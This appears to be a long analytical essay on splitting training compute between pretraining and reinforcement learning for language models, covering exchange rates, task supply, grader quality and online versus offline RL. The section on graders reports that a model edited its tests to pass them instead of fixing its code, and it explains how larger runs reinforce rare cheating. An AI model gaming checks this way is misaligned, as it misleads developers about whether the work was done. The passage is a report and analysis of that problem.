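*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), a self-described speculative essay, notes that RL can produce strong gains in as few as ten steps, which the information argument does not easily explain. It adds that SFT on a model's own successful rollouts gives a signal at every token but still does worse than RL on the same kind of data. The essay concludes that the difference lies in the objective, because the few bits RL gives are all about succeeding at the task, while most of what a model learns from predicting each token of a document is irrelevant to the task.

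With rollouts of 10,000 tokens and a success rate of 50%, RL provides 0.0001 bits per token, compared with 3 for pretraining. For RL to provide more relevant information per token on a given task, fewer than one in 30,000 of pretraining's bits would have to be relevant to that task. This is easy to believe for a narrow task, such as calling a company's internal tools in the right order, but much harder to believe for general competence, since a large part of ordinary text helps a little with that.

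The essay accepts that RL can only move a model a short distance from where it starts, and so works only on a base model that already succeeds some of the time. In the table above, raising the success rate from 0.1% to 10% makes each rollout about 40 times as informative, and developers would normally raise it through mid-training. Harder RL tasks therefore increase pretraining compute too, and the fact that RL's bits are better aimed doesn't by itself mean that RL should take the larger share of compute.

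Developers can also get more out of each rollout. In the game-playing program AlphaGo, a search through possible continuations suggested a better move at every turn, as Dwarkesh Patel notes in introducing his interview with Eric Jang, so the network didn't have to work out which of its moves had won the game. Language models have no equally good search, but they can read error messages. Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, use this in a method called SDPO:

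1. The model attempts a problem, and the environment returns text, for example that the program divided by zero on line 73.
2. The same model, now with that text in front of it, goes back over the original attempt and computes how probable each token seems in hindsight.
3. Training lowers the probability of tokens that now look like mistakes and raises that of tokens that look better.

If the feedback lowers a token's probability from 0.6 to 0.1, the token gets an advantage of ln(0.1/0.6), or about −1.8, while a token whose probability doesn't change gets zero. GRPO would give every token in the attempt the same advantage. The extra pass over the text takes little time because the chips can process all of its tokens at once.

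On competitive programming problems, a model with 8 billion weights reached 48.8% with SDPO and 41.2% with an improved version of GRPO, and SDPO matched GRPO's final score with a quarter of the rollouts. SDPO's advantage was less consistent on science questions and tool use, where the graders gave no written feedback and SDPO used successful attempts as feedback for failed ones. After five hours of training, SDPO trailed the better GRPO variant in three of ten comparisons. These runs used only four GPUs each, but Cursor has applied much the same idea beyond small experiments, by inserting hints into Composer 2.5's rollouts.

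On-policy distillation gives even denser feedback, because a stronger model scores every token. Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* compares this to having a coach grade each chess move, whereas ordinary RL is like learning only who won. It cites results from Alibaba's Qwen team, which brought a small model to 67.6% on a mathematics competition with 17,920 GPU-hours of RL, and to 74.4% with 1,800 GPU-hours of on-policy distillation.

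This saving is only available to a developer that already has the teacher. Hübotter and colleagues point out that no stronger teacher exists when the aim is to surpass the best current models. In *Beyond GRPO and On-Policy Distillation*, Xu, Sang and colleagues (2026) recommend pass-or-fail rewards for models that can explore and discover better behaviour, and a teacher's token-level scores for compressing that behaviour into a smaller model. If developers did this, denser feedback would remove much of the RL from small models but not from the largest ones, which account for most of a laboratory's training compute.

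SDPO's effect on RL's share of the largest models' training compute is less clear. SDPO needs only a quarter as many rollouts, but a constant improvement like this doesn't change the optimal share under the logarithmic formula. Its higher final score suggests that it may also raise the returns to further RL, which would increase the optimal share.

### What OpenAI's charts imply

Ord's other argument relies on measured scores. When OpenAI announced o1, it published two charts of accuracy on AIME, a mathematics competition. One varied the compute used for RL, and the other varied the compute used to answer each question, or inference compute. Each covers roughly a 100-fold range. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale* (2025), Ord reads the charts as showing that 100 times more inference compute raised accuracy from about 20% to 80%, while 100 times more RL compute raised it only from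 about 33% to 66%. The slope for RL is about half as steep, so RL needs about twice as many tenfold increases in compute for the same gain. Ord's rule that 10,000 times more RL compute matches 100 times more inference compute comes from this comparison.

The 10,000 figure is approximate. At 33 points per 100-fold increase, a rise from 20% to 80% would take about 4,300 times more RL. In OpenAI's later chart for o3, scores rise from about 26% to 88% over four tenfold increases, which implies about 7,400 times more RL for the same rise from 20% to 80%. Ord also finds that o3 did as well as o1 with about a third of the tokens, as the rule predicts for a model with ten times the RL. He sees the same threefold difference in tokens between o3 and GPT-5, but this supports the rule only if GPT-5 had ten times as much RL as o3, and OpenAI hasn't said that it did.

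Ord uses two earlier estimates, one of them from board games, that 1,000 times more inference is worth about as much as 100 times more training. Combined with the exchange rate between RL and inference, this implies that matching 100 times more pretraining would take about a million times more RL. Each numbered GPT model up to GPT-4 used roughly 100 times more pretraining than the one before.

RL was still worthwhile at first because it cost so little. The table below shows how training costs change as RL grows tenfold and pretraining stays the same.

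| RL compute relative to pretraining | RL share before and after a tenfold step | Growth in total training compute |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% to 9% | 1.1× |
| 10% | 9% to 50% | 1.8× |
| 100% | 50% to 91% | 5.5× |
| 1,000% | 91% to 99% | 9.2× |

In November 2025, Ord thought xAI had perhaps reached the third row and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were probably not far off. He expected another jump or two from 10 or 100 times more RL, and called that "the end of the line for cheap RL-scaling". After that, most gains from compute would have to come from letting models think for longer, which costs money every time someone uses them.

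Ord doesn't forecast RL's share, but his numbers imply one. If six tenfold increases in RL are worth two in pretraining, then *b* is a third of *a*, and the best RL share is

$$\frac{b}{a+b} = \frac{1/3}{1 + 1/3} = 25\%$$

This is well under half, but several times the share in most early reasoning models, so even a developer who accepted Ord's pessimistic figures would have wanted to increase RL in 2025. The chess experiments gave similar optimal shares, but the inputs are so rough that the agreement may be a coincidence.

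Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* (2026) argues that the evidence is too thin for conclusions this strong. It notes that OpenAI removed the numbers from the compute axes, that the charts have few points, and that scaling trends often depend on details outsiders can't see. The objection about the axes is only partly right, because Ord reproduces a version of the o1 charts with relative compute marked, which is enough to calculate a slope. The small number of points is a more serious problem, and so is the fact that the only training curves show results on a single competition.

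Epoch AI's more important objection is that better methods can change the slope. Khatri and colleagues found that their own recipe gained more than twice as much from each increase in compute as a standard version of GRPO did, though at a much smaller scale than o1. OpenAI also had little reason to make RL efficient while RL was a tiny part of its costs. Epoch AI thinks better and more varied tasks have probably steepened the slope since then.

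If that is right and RL's slope has doubled, *b* is two thirds of *a*, and the best share for RL rises from 25% to 40%. RL's slope would have to triple, with no improvement in pretraining, to justify an even split. So Epoch AI's objection is a good reason to distrust the figure of 10,000, but it doesn't establish that RL should get most of the compute.

Epoch AI also disputes that the cost of longer thinking will persist. It estimates that the price of reaching a given level of ability falls by a factor of very roughly 5 to 10 each year. To solve about 27% of the problems in FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics questions, o4-mini used around 43 million tokens in April 2025, while GPT-5.2 used around 5 million that December, at about a third of the cost. Falling prices weaken Ord's conclusion about the economics of AI more than they affect the split of training compute. They make rollouts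 cheaper too, but under the logarithmic formula that would produce better models without changing the best share of training compute for RL.

### Balancing the cost of training with the cost of use

Reiner Pope, who runs the chip start-up MatX and used to work on AI chips at Google, made a much simpler argument in an April 2026 lecture for Dwarkesh Patel's podcast. When one cost falls as another rises, their sum is often lowest where the two are equal. Pope applied this to pretraining, RL and inference, and suggested that developers spend about a third of their compute on each.

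All three costs are proportional to the number of active weights, so Pope could leave the model's size out. Against pretraining's usual 6 operations per active weight per token, RL takes between 2 and 6, depending on how many rollouts the developer actually trains on, and inference takes 2. Pope also assumed that chips are only about 30% as efficient when they generate text. He first multiplied by this factor when he should have divided, and corrected himself during the lecture. Dividing by it, a token of RL costs

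$$\frac{2\text{ to }6}{6 \times 0.3} \approx 1.1\text{ to }3.3$$

times as much as a token of pretraining. Pope settled on 1.5 for RL and 1 for inference, and concluded that a model should see about as many tokens in pretraining as it generates in RL and as users later draw from it, give or take factors he couldn't estimate. He guessed that a leading model serves 50 million tokens per second for two months, or around 200 trillion in all. RL on anything like that scale would be thousands of times larger than R1-Zero's, and developers would need enough worthwhile tasks to fill it.

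Dwarkesh Patel proposed a different split in the same conversation, with half for inference and a quarter each for pretraining and RL. Pope replied that he couldn't really argue for one over the other. Pretraining and RL are equal in both splits, so RL's share of training is half either way.

That half is measured in machine time or money. If RL and pretraining get the same machine time, but RL runs at 30% of pretraining's efficiency, RL's share of the FLOP is 0.3/1.3, or 23%.

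The rule that costs should be equal also does not always hold. It holds when one cost grows in proportion to some quantity *x* and the other shrinks in proportion to 1/*x*. If the growing cost is proportional to *x*² instead, the sum is lowest when the shrinking cost is twice as large as the growing one. In general, the exponents determine the best ratio between the two costs. For pretraining and RL, an equal split is correct only if *a* equals *b*, so anyone forecasting the crossover needs to find out whether it does. Pope acknowledged that laboratories know better than he does how productive more RL is compared with more pretraining.

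Ord's exchange rates, though uncertain, imply that the returns to pretraining, inference and RL are in the ratio 3 : 2 : 1. The cheapest way for a developer to reach a given level of performance would then be to divide its spending in the same ratio. This calculation ignores the higher cost of running a larger model.

| | Pretraining | Inference | RL | RL's share of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
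| Pope's equal split | 33% | 33% | 33% | 50% |
| Dwarkesh Patel's alternative | 25% | 50% | 25% | 50% |
| Split from Ord's exchange rates | 50% | 33% | 17% | 25% |

Pope's starting point has one clear advantage over comparing only pretraining and RL, which is that it includes the cost of answering users. A developer with hundreds of millions of users can justify much more training if it makes each answer cheaper, and RL can do that by teaching the model to reach the same result in fewer tokens.

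### Slow progress and a large share

RL's inefficiency is a reason for developers to give it a small part of their compute only if pretraining can do the same job. The table compares three ways the stages might combine, where *k* is again the factor by which RL is less efficient.

| Relationship between the stages | Formula for performance or error | Effect of a larger *k* on RL's best share |
|---|---|---|
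| Either stage can replace the other | performance depends on *P* + *R*/*k* | falls to zero |
| Each doubling adds a fixed gain | *a* ln *P* + *b* ln(*R*/*k*) | none |
| Each stage removes its own errors | *A P*^(−α) + *B*(*R*/*k*)^(−β) | rises |

In the last row, RL takes a larger share of compute because it is less efficient. With α = 0.3, β = 0.1 and a starting share of 20%, making RL a million times less efficient would raise its optimal share to about 45% of the same total budget. The model would be much worse, but the developer would put more compute into RL because nothing else could remove the errors that RL removes.

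RL's share of compute can also differ from its share of progress in the logarithmic case. Suppose a tenfold increase in pretraining adds 12 points and a tenfold increase in RL adds 4, the ratio that Ord's figures imply. A laboratory that gives RL 60% of its compute is well past the best share of 25%, but its model scores only about 1.8 points lower than it would at that share. If the laboratory's whole budget grows tenfold with the same split, the model gains 16 points, and RL provides a quarter of that gain while taking most of the compute.

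On those figures, RL should get more than half of training compute only if its returns tripled or the returns to pretraining fell by two thirds. Ord believes that progress from pretraining has stalled. If he is right, his exchange rate between the two stages, which draws on estimates from 2021 and 2023, is already too favourable to pretraining, and RL's best share could pass half because pretraining yields less. Kourabi and Patel report that Google, Anthropic and xAI all gained a lot from larger pretraining runs, which is evidence against his view. But if pretraining has stalled, we should expect both slower progress and a larger RL share.

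## Practical limits on the growth of RL

Extra chips help RL only if the developer has enough tasks that the model sometimes solves and sometimes fails, with graders that are hard to fool. RL also takes calendar time, because the model can't learn from an attempt until a grader has scored it. And the developer needs the same chips to serve customers and pretrain models. The formulas for dividing compute omit these limits by assuming that a developer can move any amount of it from pretraining to RL.

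### Building a task

Developers can automate the creation of coding tasks more easily than that of most other tasks. Kourabi and Patel use a public collection, SWE-rebench, to show how laboratories probably build them. Its pipeline starts from 450,000 proposed code changes in 30,000 GitHub repositories and keeps those that fixed a described problem and added or changed tests. A language model reads each repository and writes instructions for installing it. The pipeline then runs the tests before and after applying the original fix, and keeps a task only if at least one test fails beforehand, all the failing tests pass afterwards, and nothing else breaks. This leaves 21,336 tasks, fewer than 5% of the original changes. A developer can get more tasks from the same repositories by having a model insert bugs into working code and keeping each bug that breaks a test.

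Training environments for office work take more labour to build. For an article in Epoch AI's newsletter, Barber and Denain gathered answers from 18 people at environment start-ups and AI laboratories. A simple copy of a website costs about $20,000, and one interviewee mentioned around $300,000 for a faithful copy of a product like Slack. One copy can support hundreds of tasks, but each task needs its own instructions and grader, which usually add $200 to $2,000 per task. Exclusive use costs four or five times as much.

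Each improvement in the model also makes some tasks too easy to be useful for training. Several interviewees wanted the model to succeed on at least 2–3% of attempts at a task, and one suggested dropping a task once the success rate reaches about 70%. Jerry Wu, who runs the nine-person environment company Halluminate, told reporters that environments must become about twice as complex every six to eight months to keep improving leading models, according to Inc. Russia. He has an obvious interest in saying so, but any developer whose model keeps improving will need harder tasks.

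### How many tasks a large run needs

Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, estimated how much compute one task absorbs. Their company, Mechanize, sells environments. They assumed 64 attempts of 500,000 tokens each, at the $15 per million tokens that xAI charged for Grok 4:

$$64 \times 500{,}000 \times \frac{15}{1{,}000{,}000} = 480\ \text{dollars}$$

At that rate, one pass over all of SWE-rebench would use about $10 million of compute. An RL run costing $1 billion would need about two million tasks, or a hundred passes over SWE-rebench.

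The number of tasks required may be much higher. Erdil and colleagues based their figure of 64 attempts per task on DeepSeek-R1, but DeepSeek later disclosed that it used 16. A developer's own cost per token is also lower than the price it charges. If a developer makes 16 attempts per task and its cost is a third of the price, it would spend only $40 on each task and need 25 million tasks to use the same budget.

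Mechanize's *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL* estimates that RL on the scale of frontier pretraining needs enough tasks to take people roughly 10,000 years. It scales this up from R1, for which it assumes six years of tasks and 6 × 10²³ FLOP. DeepSeek's disclosures imply about a hundredth of that FLOP figure. If the six-year figure is right, the same reasoning gives several hundred thousand years. Nobody will write that many tasks by hand, so a developer would have to run the model on each task far more times than DeepSeek did, or choose tasks that take the model much longer.

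Attempts are already getting longer. Erdil and colleagues cite an estimate that transcript length grows about fivefold a year, roughly as fast as total training compute has grown. If both trends hold, a developer could keep RL's share steady with a fixed number of tasks. To raise the share, it would need more tasks or more attempts at each one.

### Money and quality control

Money doesn't seem to be the main constraint on supply. Barber and Denain cite a press report that Anthropic discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in a year. By comparison, they give a projection of about $19 billion for OpenAI's research compute in 2026. Investors are also funding rapid expansion. Mercor, which recruits experts to write tasks and grading rubrics, doubled its valuation to $20 billion in about a year, according to CNA's *AI training startup Mercor valued at $20 billion in latest funding round*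 (2026). Its chief executive claims $3 billion in gross annualised revenue, according to NDTV's *At 23, Two Indian-Origin Billionaires Double Wealth, Now Worth $4.2 Billion Each* (2026), though this includes evaluation work as well as training data.

Other companies are buying records of real work to make simulations more realistic. Micro1 plans to spend $1 billion in a year on companies' internal data, paying a medium-sized company $100,000 to $2 million, according to Inc. Russia. Jacobs reports in *Slack chats and internal data from failed startups* that failed start-ups have sold their messages, documents and code for $10,000 to $100,000.

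Barber and Denain's interviewees were more worried about quality. One founder said that finding experts is fairly easy, but managing them and checking their work is hard. Another said that the only limit on the company's revenue was the difficulty of producing enough tasks of the required quality. This difficulty delays the crossover, because a laboratory with money can probably get chips faster than good tasks.

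Prices are one way to tell how severe the shortage is. In August 2025, Erdil and colleagues predicted that laboratories would pay a few thousand dollars per task within about a year. Barber and Denain later found that most tasks cost less than that, so the shortage was probably milder at that point than predicted. Higher prices for tasks of similar difficulty, or many more training passes over old tasks, would suggest that the shortage had become worse.

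Resale eases the shortage for laboratories that are behind. ChinaTalk's *Piggybacking to the Frontier* estimates that American vendors sell roughly $500 million of data to Chinese laboratories, including environments that American laboratories have already tested. Vendors want to resell quickly because an environment loses value as models improve.

### Graders that models learn to fool

A faulty grader rewards attempts that don't do the task. For example, a model asked to fix a bug might find the answer in a later version of the same repository. Patel and Kourabi describe how Claude 3.7 Sonnet edited the tests it had to pass instead of fixing its code. Anthropic made this much less common in Claude 4 through better environments, clearer rewards and monitoring.

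Larger runs expose more of these flaws. Suppose the model finds a way to cheat in one attempt out of 100,000. It has about a 10% chance of finding it in a run of 10,000 attempts, but will find it about 100 times in a run of 10 million. If all the other attempts at that task fail, the update strongly reinforces the cheating one. A grader that was good enough for one run may therefore fail in a run a thousand times larger.

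Barber and Denain's interviewees consistently named resistance to cheating as the most important quality of an environment, even though models had become less prone to cheat over the previous year. As RL grows, it needs better graders, which make each task more expensive and delay the crossover. If developers reported stopping runs because rewards kept rising while scores on separate tests did not, that would be good evidence that grader quality was limiting RL. Much longer runs in which both kept rising would suggest that graders were still good enough.

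Even a sound grader can only test what is in the environment. In Dwarkesh Patel's *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Beren Millidge of the AI developer Zyphra says models could come to excel at everything people put into an environment but remain worse at real work. He thinks this is unlikely, because RL already generalizes to some extent. If it did happen, developers would have less reason to keep spending on RL in simulated environments.

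### Environments written by models

Redwood Research wrote in 2025 that models would struggle to build high-quality environments mostly on their own, and that trends didn't suggest this would change very soon. Researchers have since automated much of the work. *Agent World Model* (2026) presents a pipeline that generated 1,000 environments, built from code and databases, for training agents to use tools. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) surveys many similar systems, especially for coding. In one of them, agents break a working command-line environment to produce records of errors.

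RL tasks need to be hard and varied as well as numerous. *AutoGym* (2026) reports that tasks a model writes in a single pass often look hard only because their wording is convoluted, and that models of similar ability can solve them. *ReSyn* (2026) found that training on a larger number of distinct environments gave substantially better results, even when the total number of task instances stayed the same.

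Vendors seem to rely heavily on models too. Mercor spends three times as much on inference as on employees' salaries, according to PYMNTS's *Mercor Raises $750 Million for AI Training Platform* (2026). This is weak evidence that models have replaced experts, because Mercor may use some of the inference to test tasks, and the salary figure may exclude payments to outside experts.

If models could write sound tasks at the edge of their own ability, the supply of tasks would grow with compute. Removing this limit would probably bring the crossover forward more than removing any other limit on tasks. A developer could show that models can do this by training a frontier model mostly on model-written tasks and getting results on outside tests that match those from training on expert-written tasks. None of the projects above has done that.

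### Ten-minute and ten-hour attempts

Suppose the system waits for every rollout in a batch to finish, then takes five minutes to update the weights. The table compares rollouts of 10 minutes and 10 hours.

| | 10-minute rollouts | 10-hour rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| Time per update | 15 minutes | 10 hours 5 minutes |
| Updates per day | 96 | 2.4 |
| Time for 1,000 updates | 10 days | 420 days |
| Updates in a 90-day run | 8,640 | 214 |

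More chips would allow more rollouts at once, but they wouldn't make a single rollout finish much sooner. Asynchronous RL can update the model without waiting for rollouts to finish. But if it updates every five minutes, the copy of the model that starts a 10-hour rollout is 120 updates old by the end, compared with two for a 10-minute rollout. Kourabi and Patel report that swapping in new weights during rollouts can roughly double the number of updates in a given time, which helps but is small compared with a fortyfold loss.

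A laboratory can still use a lot of compute on RL when rollouts are long. Over 90 days, the chips that generate rollouts are at least as busy in the right-hand column as in the left, but the model gets far fewer chances to learn from its own improved behaviour. An experimental trial of 200 updates also takes 84 days with the long rollouts, compared with two days with the short ones.

Longer rollouts could therefore either hasten or delay the crossover. They use more compute per task, which partly makes up for a shortage of tasks, but developers will hesitate to run them if the returns fall too far. Developers can shorten the wait for each reward by splitting a long task into parts and rewarding each part separately. If they still relied on this method for tasks that take a day, rollout time would probably be limiting the growth of RL. A successful training run on whole day-long tasks would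 show that this limit had eased.

### Generation time and the choice of chips

Rollout generation already takes up most of the time in many RL systems. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour, Assuncao et al., 2026) cites earlier measurements of roughly 70%, 85% and over 90% of each step, but reports lower figures from its own tests. *ROSE* (Gao, Zhao et al., 2026) measured over 70% for agents in simple text-based worlds. *Libra* (2026) and *TAILROLL* (2026) report times in seconds, from which the shares in the table are calculated.

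| Study | Workload | Share of time spent on generation |
|---|---|---|
| Gholipour and colleagues | short answers | 49% |
| Gholipour and colleagues | longer reasoning | 58% |
| *TAILROLL* | mathematics, up to 16,000 tokens | 62% |
| Gao and colleagues | agents, up to 32,000 tokens | over 70% |
| *Libra* | 1,000-token sequences | 18% |
| *Libra* | 32,000-token sequences | 84% |

The shares for *Libra* count only generation and training. Between its two rows, generation time rises 95-fold and training time only 3.9-fold.

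A few slow attempts cause much of the delay. In *Libra*'s measurements on coding tasks, the longest 10% of attempts took more than half of the rollout time. *Heddle* (2026) found that the slowest attempt took over four times as long as the median. Better scheduling can reduce this delay somewhat. In the run shown in the table, *TAILROLL* cut generation time by 34% and the time for the whole step by 22%.

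Slow generation brings forward the date when RL takes most of the chip-hours used in training, but not necessarily the date when it takes most of the FLOP. Better scheduling would narrow the gap between the two measures. Developers could show how large the gap is by publishing the utilization of their RL chips.

Memory usually limits the speed of generation, so Kourabi and Patel think Amazon's Trainium chips are attractive for RL, since Amazon's memory costs are low. For agents, arithmetic speed matters too. In Gao and colleagues' tests, 77–86% of the tokens were input to the model, such as the results of its actions, rather than text it generated, and a chip can process input tokens in parallel. The environments mostly run on ordinary CPU servers.

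Rollouts also don't need to run next to the chips that update the weights. Gao and colleagues, from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology and Alibaba, ran them on chips that were serving customers at the same time. Their system, ROSE, sends new weights between data centres within 20 seconds over a fairly slow link. This is possible because an RL update leaves over 95% of the weights unchanged. ROSE processed 1.3 to 3.3 times as much training data per second as systems with a fixed set of chips, while staying within the response-time limits for customers.

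RL could use spare capacity on serving chips that doesn't suit a large pretraining run, which could bring the crossover forward. But the evidence comes from small systems. Gao and colleagues tested models of up to 32 billion weights on at most 64 serving chips. When they replayed one day of recorded traffic on eight chips, the chips used only 19% of their computing capacity on average. A laboratory that is short of chips may have much less spare capacity.

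### Customers and experiments

Demand from customers grew quickly in 2026. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter. Anthropic agreed to rent xAI's entire Colossus 1 data centre. The hourly price of AI chips rose by about 30% during the year. OpenAI had roughly quadrupled its computing power each year, reaching the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100 chips at the end of 2025.

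Serving more customers leaves less compute for all training, but it doesn't by itself favour pretraining or RL. RL can use chips when customer demand is low, but it competes more directly with customers when demand is high because both generate text. Experiments are also likely to compete with final RL runs, especially if each experiment takes weeks. Epoch AI does not break down the laboratories' compute by purpose. If a laboratory published such a breakdown, RL use that grew at night but stayed flat during the day would suggest that customers were limiting RL.

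### The case for larger pretraining runs

A lab whose compute quadruples every year soon has far more compute than it used to pretrain its current base model. Kourabi and Patel say OpenAI has fixed the problems that kept it on an old base model, and they expect faster progress as a result. A new base model also benefits every product the lab builds on it, which makes a large pretraining run easier to justify.

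Each larger base model lowers RL's share of training compute, at least temporarily. Suppose a base model takes 100 units of compute, and three successive releases built on it have received cumulative totals of 40, 100 and 150 units of RL. RL's share rises from 29% to 50% and then to 60%. If the next base model takes 500 units and its first release gets 300 units of RL, twice as much as any earlier release, RL's share still falls to 37.5%.

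This pattern may already be common. ChinaTalk asserts that Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 share a base model and that all the improvement between them therefore came from post-training, but it cites no confirmation from Anthropic. RL could take more than half of the training compute for a late release on an old base model years before it normally does so. If a series of new base models used much more pretraining compute than Grok 4, and RL compute grew less than proportionally, that would show that pretraining was keeping RL's share down.

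### The limits of text

If laboratories run short of useful text, pretraining should become less attractive. Dwarkesh Podcast's *The data black hole at the center of AI* estimates that frontier models are trained on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. If model size and training text grow at about the same rate, as is usual, then increasing compute fivefold each year requires about 2.2 times as much text each year. A laboratory that used 50 trillion tokens would need 500 trillion within three years.

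A larger model can't fully make up for missing text. The Chinchilla scaling law, which DeepMind researchers published in 2022, expresses pretraining loss as

$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{0.34}} + \frac{B}{D^{0.28}}$$

where *N* is the number of weights, *D* is the number of tokens, and *E*, *A* and *B* are constants. At the best balance between model size and text, the term with *N* is about 0.82 times as large as the term with *D*. An infinitely large model would remove the *N* term completely. To lower the loss by the same amount while keeping the balance, a developer would need about

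$$1.82^{1/0.28} \approx 8.5$$

times as much text, and about 50 times as much compute. If the supply of text stopped growing, even an infinitely large model could therefore deliver only about as much progress as two and a half years of ordinary fivefold growth. The law's constants come from much smaller models, so these numbers are approximate.

A shortage of text would therefore increase the optimal share of compute for RL, and could also push developers towards methods like Tencent's, which turn ordinary text into RL tasks. But developers can also repeat good documents, add images and video, or train on text that models wrote, including old rollouts, and most of that training would count as pretraining.

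Larger clusters already exist, but the effect of limited text depends on how well substitutes for new text work. At the largest laboratories, new pretraining runs therefore seem more likely to delay the point at which RL takes most training compute over the next year or two than a shortage of text is to bring it forward. That would change if developers' token counts levelled off while their compute kept growing, and each larger base model brought a smaller improvement than the last.

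## How much RL already learns from fresh attempts

Most RL compute for language models is very probably online already, if "online" means only that the model being trained, or a very recent copy, keeps producing the data. Nobody has measured the share directly, but nearly all the large RL runs that developers have described generate new rollouts during training, and these runs use far more compute than training on a stored dataset.

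### What developers' reports describe

DeepSeek generated each batch of R1-Zero's rollouts shortly before training on it. According to Khatri and colleagues, MiniMax-M1 and Alibaba's Qwen3 were trained in much the same way. Mistral's Magistral uses PipelineRL, a system in which generation never stops and every update goes immediately to the generating chips. *Composer 2 Technical Report* describes a similar arrangement at Cursor, and *Apriel-Reasoner* (2026) reports using PipelineRL for all of that model's RL.

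Other developers collect a dataset, train on it, collect a new one with the improved model, and repeat. Lambert shows this as a common pattern in post-training, with DPO among the methods used in each round. A few train on one fixed dataset throughout, as in *PCL-Reasoner-V1.5* (2026).

| Source of the data | Examples |
|---|---|
| Fresh rollouts | DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3, MiniMax-M1, Magistral, Apriel-Reasoner, Composer 2 |
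| Repeated rounds of collection and training | iterative DPO |
| One fixed dataset | standard DPO, OffSeeker, PCL-Reasoner-V1.5 |

On-policy distillation is hard to place in these rows because it uses fresh data but isn't clearly RL. Lambert lists MiMo-V2-Flash, DeepSeek V4, Nemotron 3 Ultra and the latest GPT models as trained with it. Counting it as RL would raise the share of RL that uses fresh data, while leaving it out would make little difference to the proportions of the rest.

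The table is weakest on the companies with the largest budgets. Lambert reproduces a SemiAnalysis chart of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined compute, in which post-training and RL grow from 5% in early 2024 to an estimated 55% in late 2026, while pretraining falls from 67% to 7%. If the chart is roughly right, these two companies' methods largely determine the answer for the whole industry. But the later quarters are estimates, and the chart doesn't separate RL from other post-training.

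Lambert also shows a little evidence from Microsoft AI, which measured a million rollouts from a single day of a production run. R1-Zero's whole run produced 5.3 million in about eight days.

### Why fresh rollouts use so much compute

Training on a token takes about 6 floating-point operations (FLOP) per active weight, and generating it takes about 2 more. An update on fresh data therefore needs about a third more FLOP than one on stored data. The difference in chip-hours is much larger, because generation uses chips inefficiently. In a typical run by Khatri and colleagues, 64 of the 80 chips generated rollouts and 16 updated the weights. If the same 16 chips had trained on stored rollouts, each update would have needed a fifth of the chip-hours.

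Offline RL also requires generating a dataset, but only once. *PCL-Reasoner-V1.5* describes this as a major advantage because a developer can reuse the same data to test different training settings ("infer once, train many"), but says offline RL works best for refining models that are already strong.

The length of the runs matters even more. OffSeeker's 21,000 preference pairs contain 42,000 attempts. The largest run by Khatri and colleagues made about 7,400 updates with 2,048 attempts each, or about 15 million attempts. If nine projects each used a dataset the size of OffSeeker's and one other project made a run this long, that run would account for about 98% of all the attempts. Offline methods could therefore be very common in published research and still use a tiny part of the compute.

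### The same tasks with stored and fresh data

The clearest comparison of offline and online training comes from Lanchantin and colleagues, who trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on maths problems and, separately, on ordinary chat requests. They scored the maths answers automatically and the chat answers with a reward model. The table gives accuracy on Math500 and the win rate on AlpacaEval, a chat benchmark judged by GPT-4.

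| Training | Updates between refreshes of the generating copy | Math500 | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 47.4% | 27.3% |
| Offline DPO | never refreshed | 53.7% | 53.2% |
| Semi-online DPO | 100 | 58.9% | unstable |
| Semi-online DPO | 10 | 57.2% | 81.6% |
| Semi-online DPO | 5 | not tested | 78.7% |
| Online DPO | 1 | 58.7% | 83.1% |
| Online GRPO | 1 | 58.1% | 75.2% |

Offline DPO achieved only about half the improvement of online DPO. But in maths, refreshing the copy of the model that generates responses every 100 updates recovered the whole difference. The differences among the refreshed runs on Math500 are mostly within the margin of error, so the experiment is much better evidence for refreshing the copy at all than for refreshing it at every update.

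Long intervals worked less well for chat. The 1,000 training prompts filled only 32 updates, so an interval of 100 meant going through all of them about three times with the same old copy of the model, and training became unstable.

These results come from one model with 8 billion weights, and they compare final scores, not scores per chip-hour. But the gap may persist in larger models. According to *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025), an earlier study by Tang and colleagues found that online preference training beat offline training and that increasing model size alone didn't change this.

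Some training algorithms tolerate staler data than others. *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) describes using SFT to shorten a model's reasoning. With fresh samples, the model's answers became much shorter and stayed accurate. With data collected in only seven rounds over the equivalent of 350 updates, the answers shortened only a little and accuracy fell substantially. An interval of about 50 updates was therefore too long for SFT, although DPO had worked with an interval of 100 in maths.

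### How asynchronous RL works

Large runs accept some staleness because it keeps the chips busy. Suppose the generating chips, or generators, hold version 10 of the model:

1. The generators write rollouts and record the probability they gave to each token.
2. Meanwhile, a separate group of chips, the trainers, uses earlier rollouts to produce versions 11, 12 and 13.
3. The version 10 rollouts finish, receive their rewards and go to the trainers.
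4. The trainers calculate how probable each token is under version 13 and use the ratio of new to old probability to correct its effect on the update.
5. The update produces version 14, and the trainers send its weights to the generators, which in some systems load them in the middle of a rollout.

The ratio corrects for how often each token appears in the data. If version 10 wrote a token in 20 of 100 attempts and version 13 would write it in 30, the old data contain too few examples of it. Counting each example 1.5 times makes up for the shortfall.

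In *LlamaRL*, Meta multiplies each token's advantage by this ratio, up to a cap. The engineers found that caps between 2 and 10 worked well. The example below uses a cap of 4 and the advantages from the earlier coding task, in which three of eight attempts passed.

| Token | Old probability | New probability | Ratio | Advantage | Corrected advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of a correct fix | 0.20 | 0.30 | 1.5 | +0.625 | +0.94 |
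| A rare step in a correct fix | 0.01 | 0.20 | 20, capped at 4 | +0.625 | +2.50 |
| A mistake the model now seldom makes | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.25 | −0.375 | −0.09 |

Without the cap, the rare step would have an advantage of +12.5 and could dominate the update. The cap makes the correction slightly wrong on average but much less erratic. Correcting each token separately also helps, because ratios multiply over a rollout. If every token in a 1,000-token answer became 1% more probable, the ratio for the whole answer would be about 21,000.

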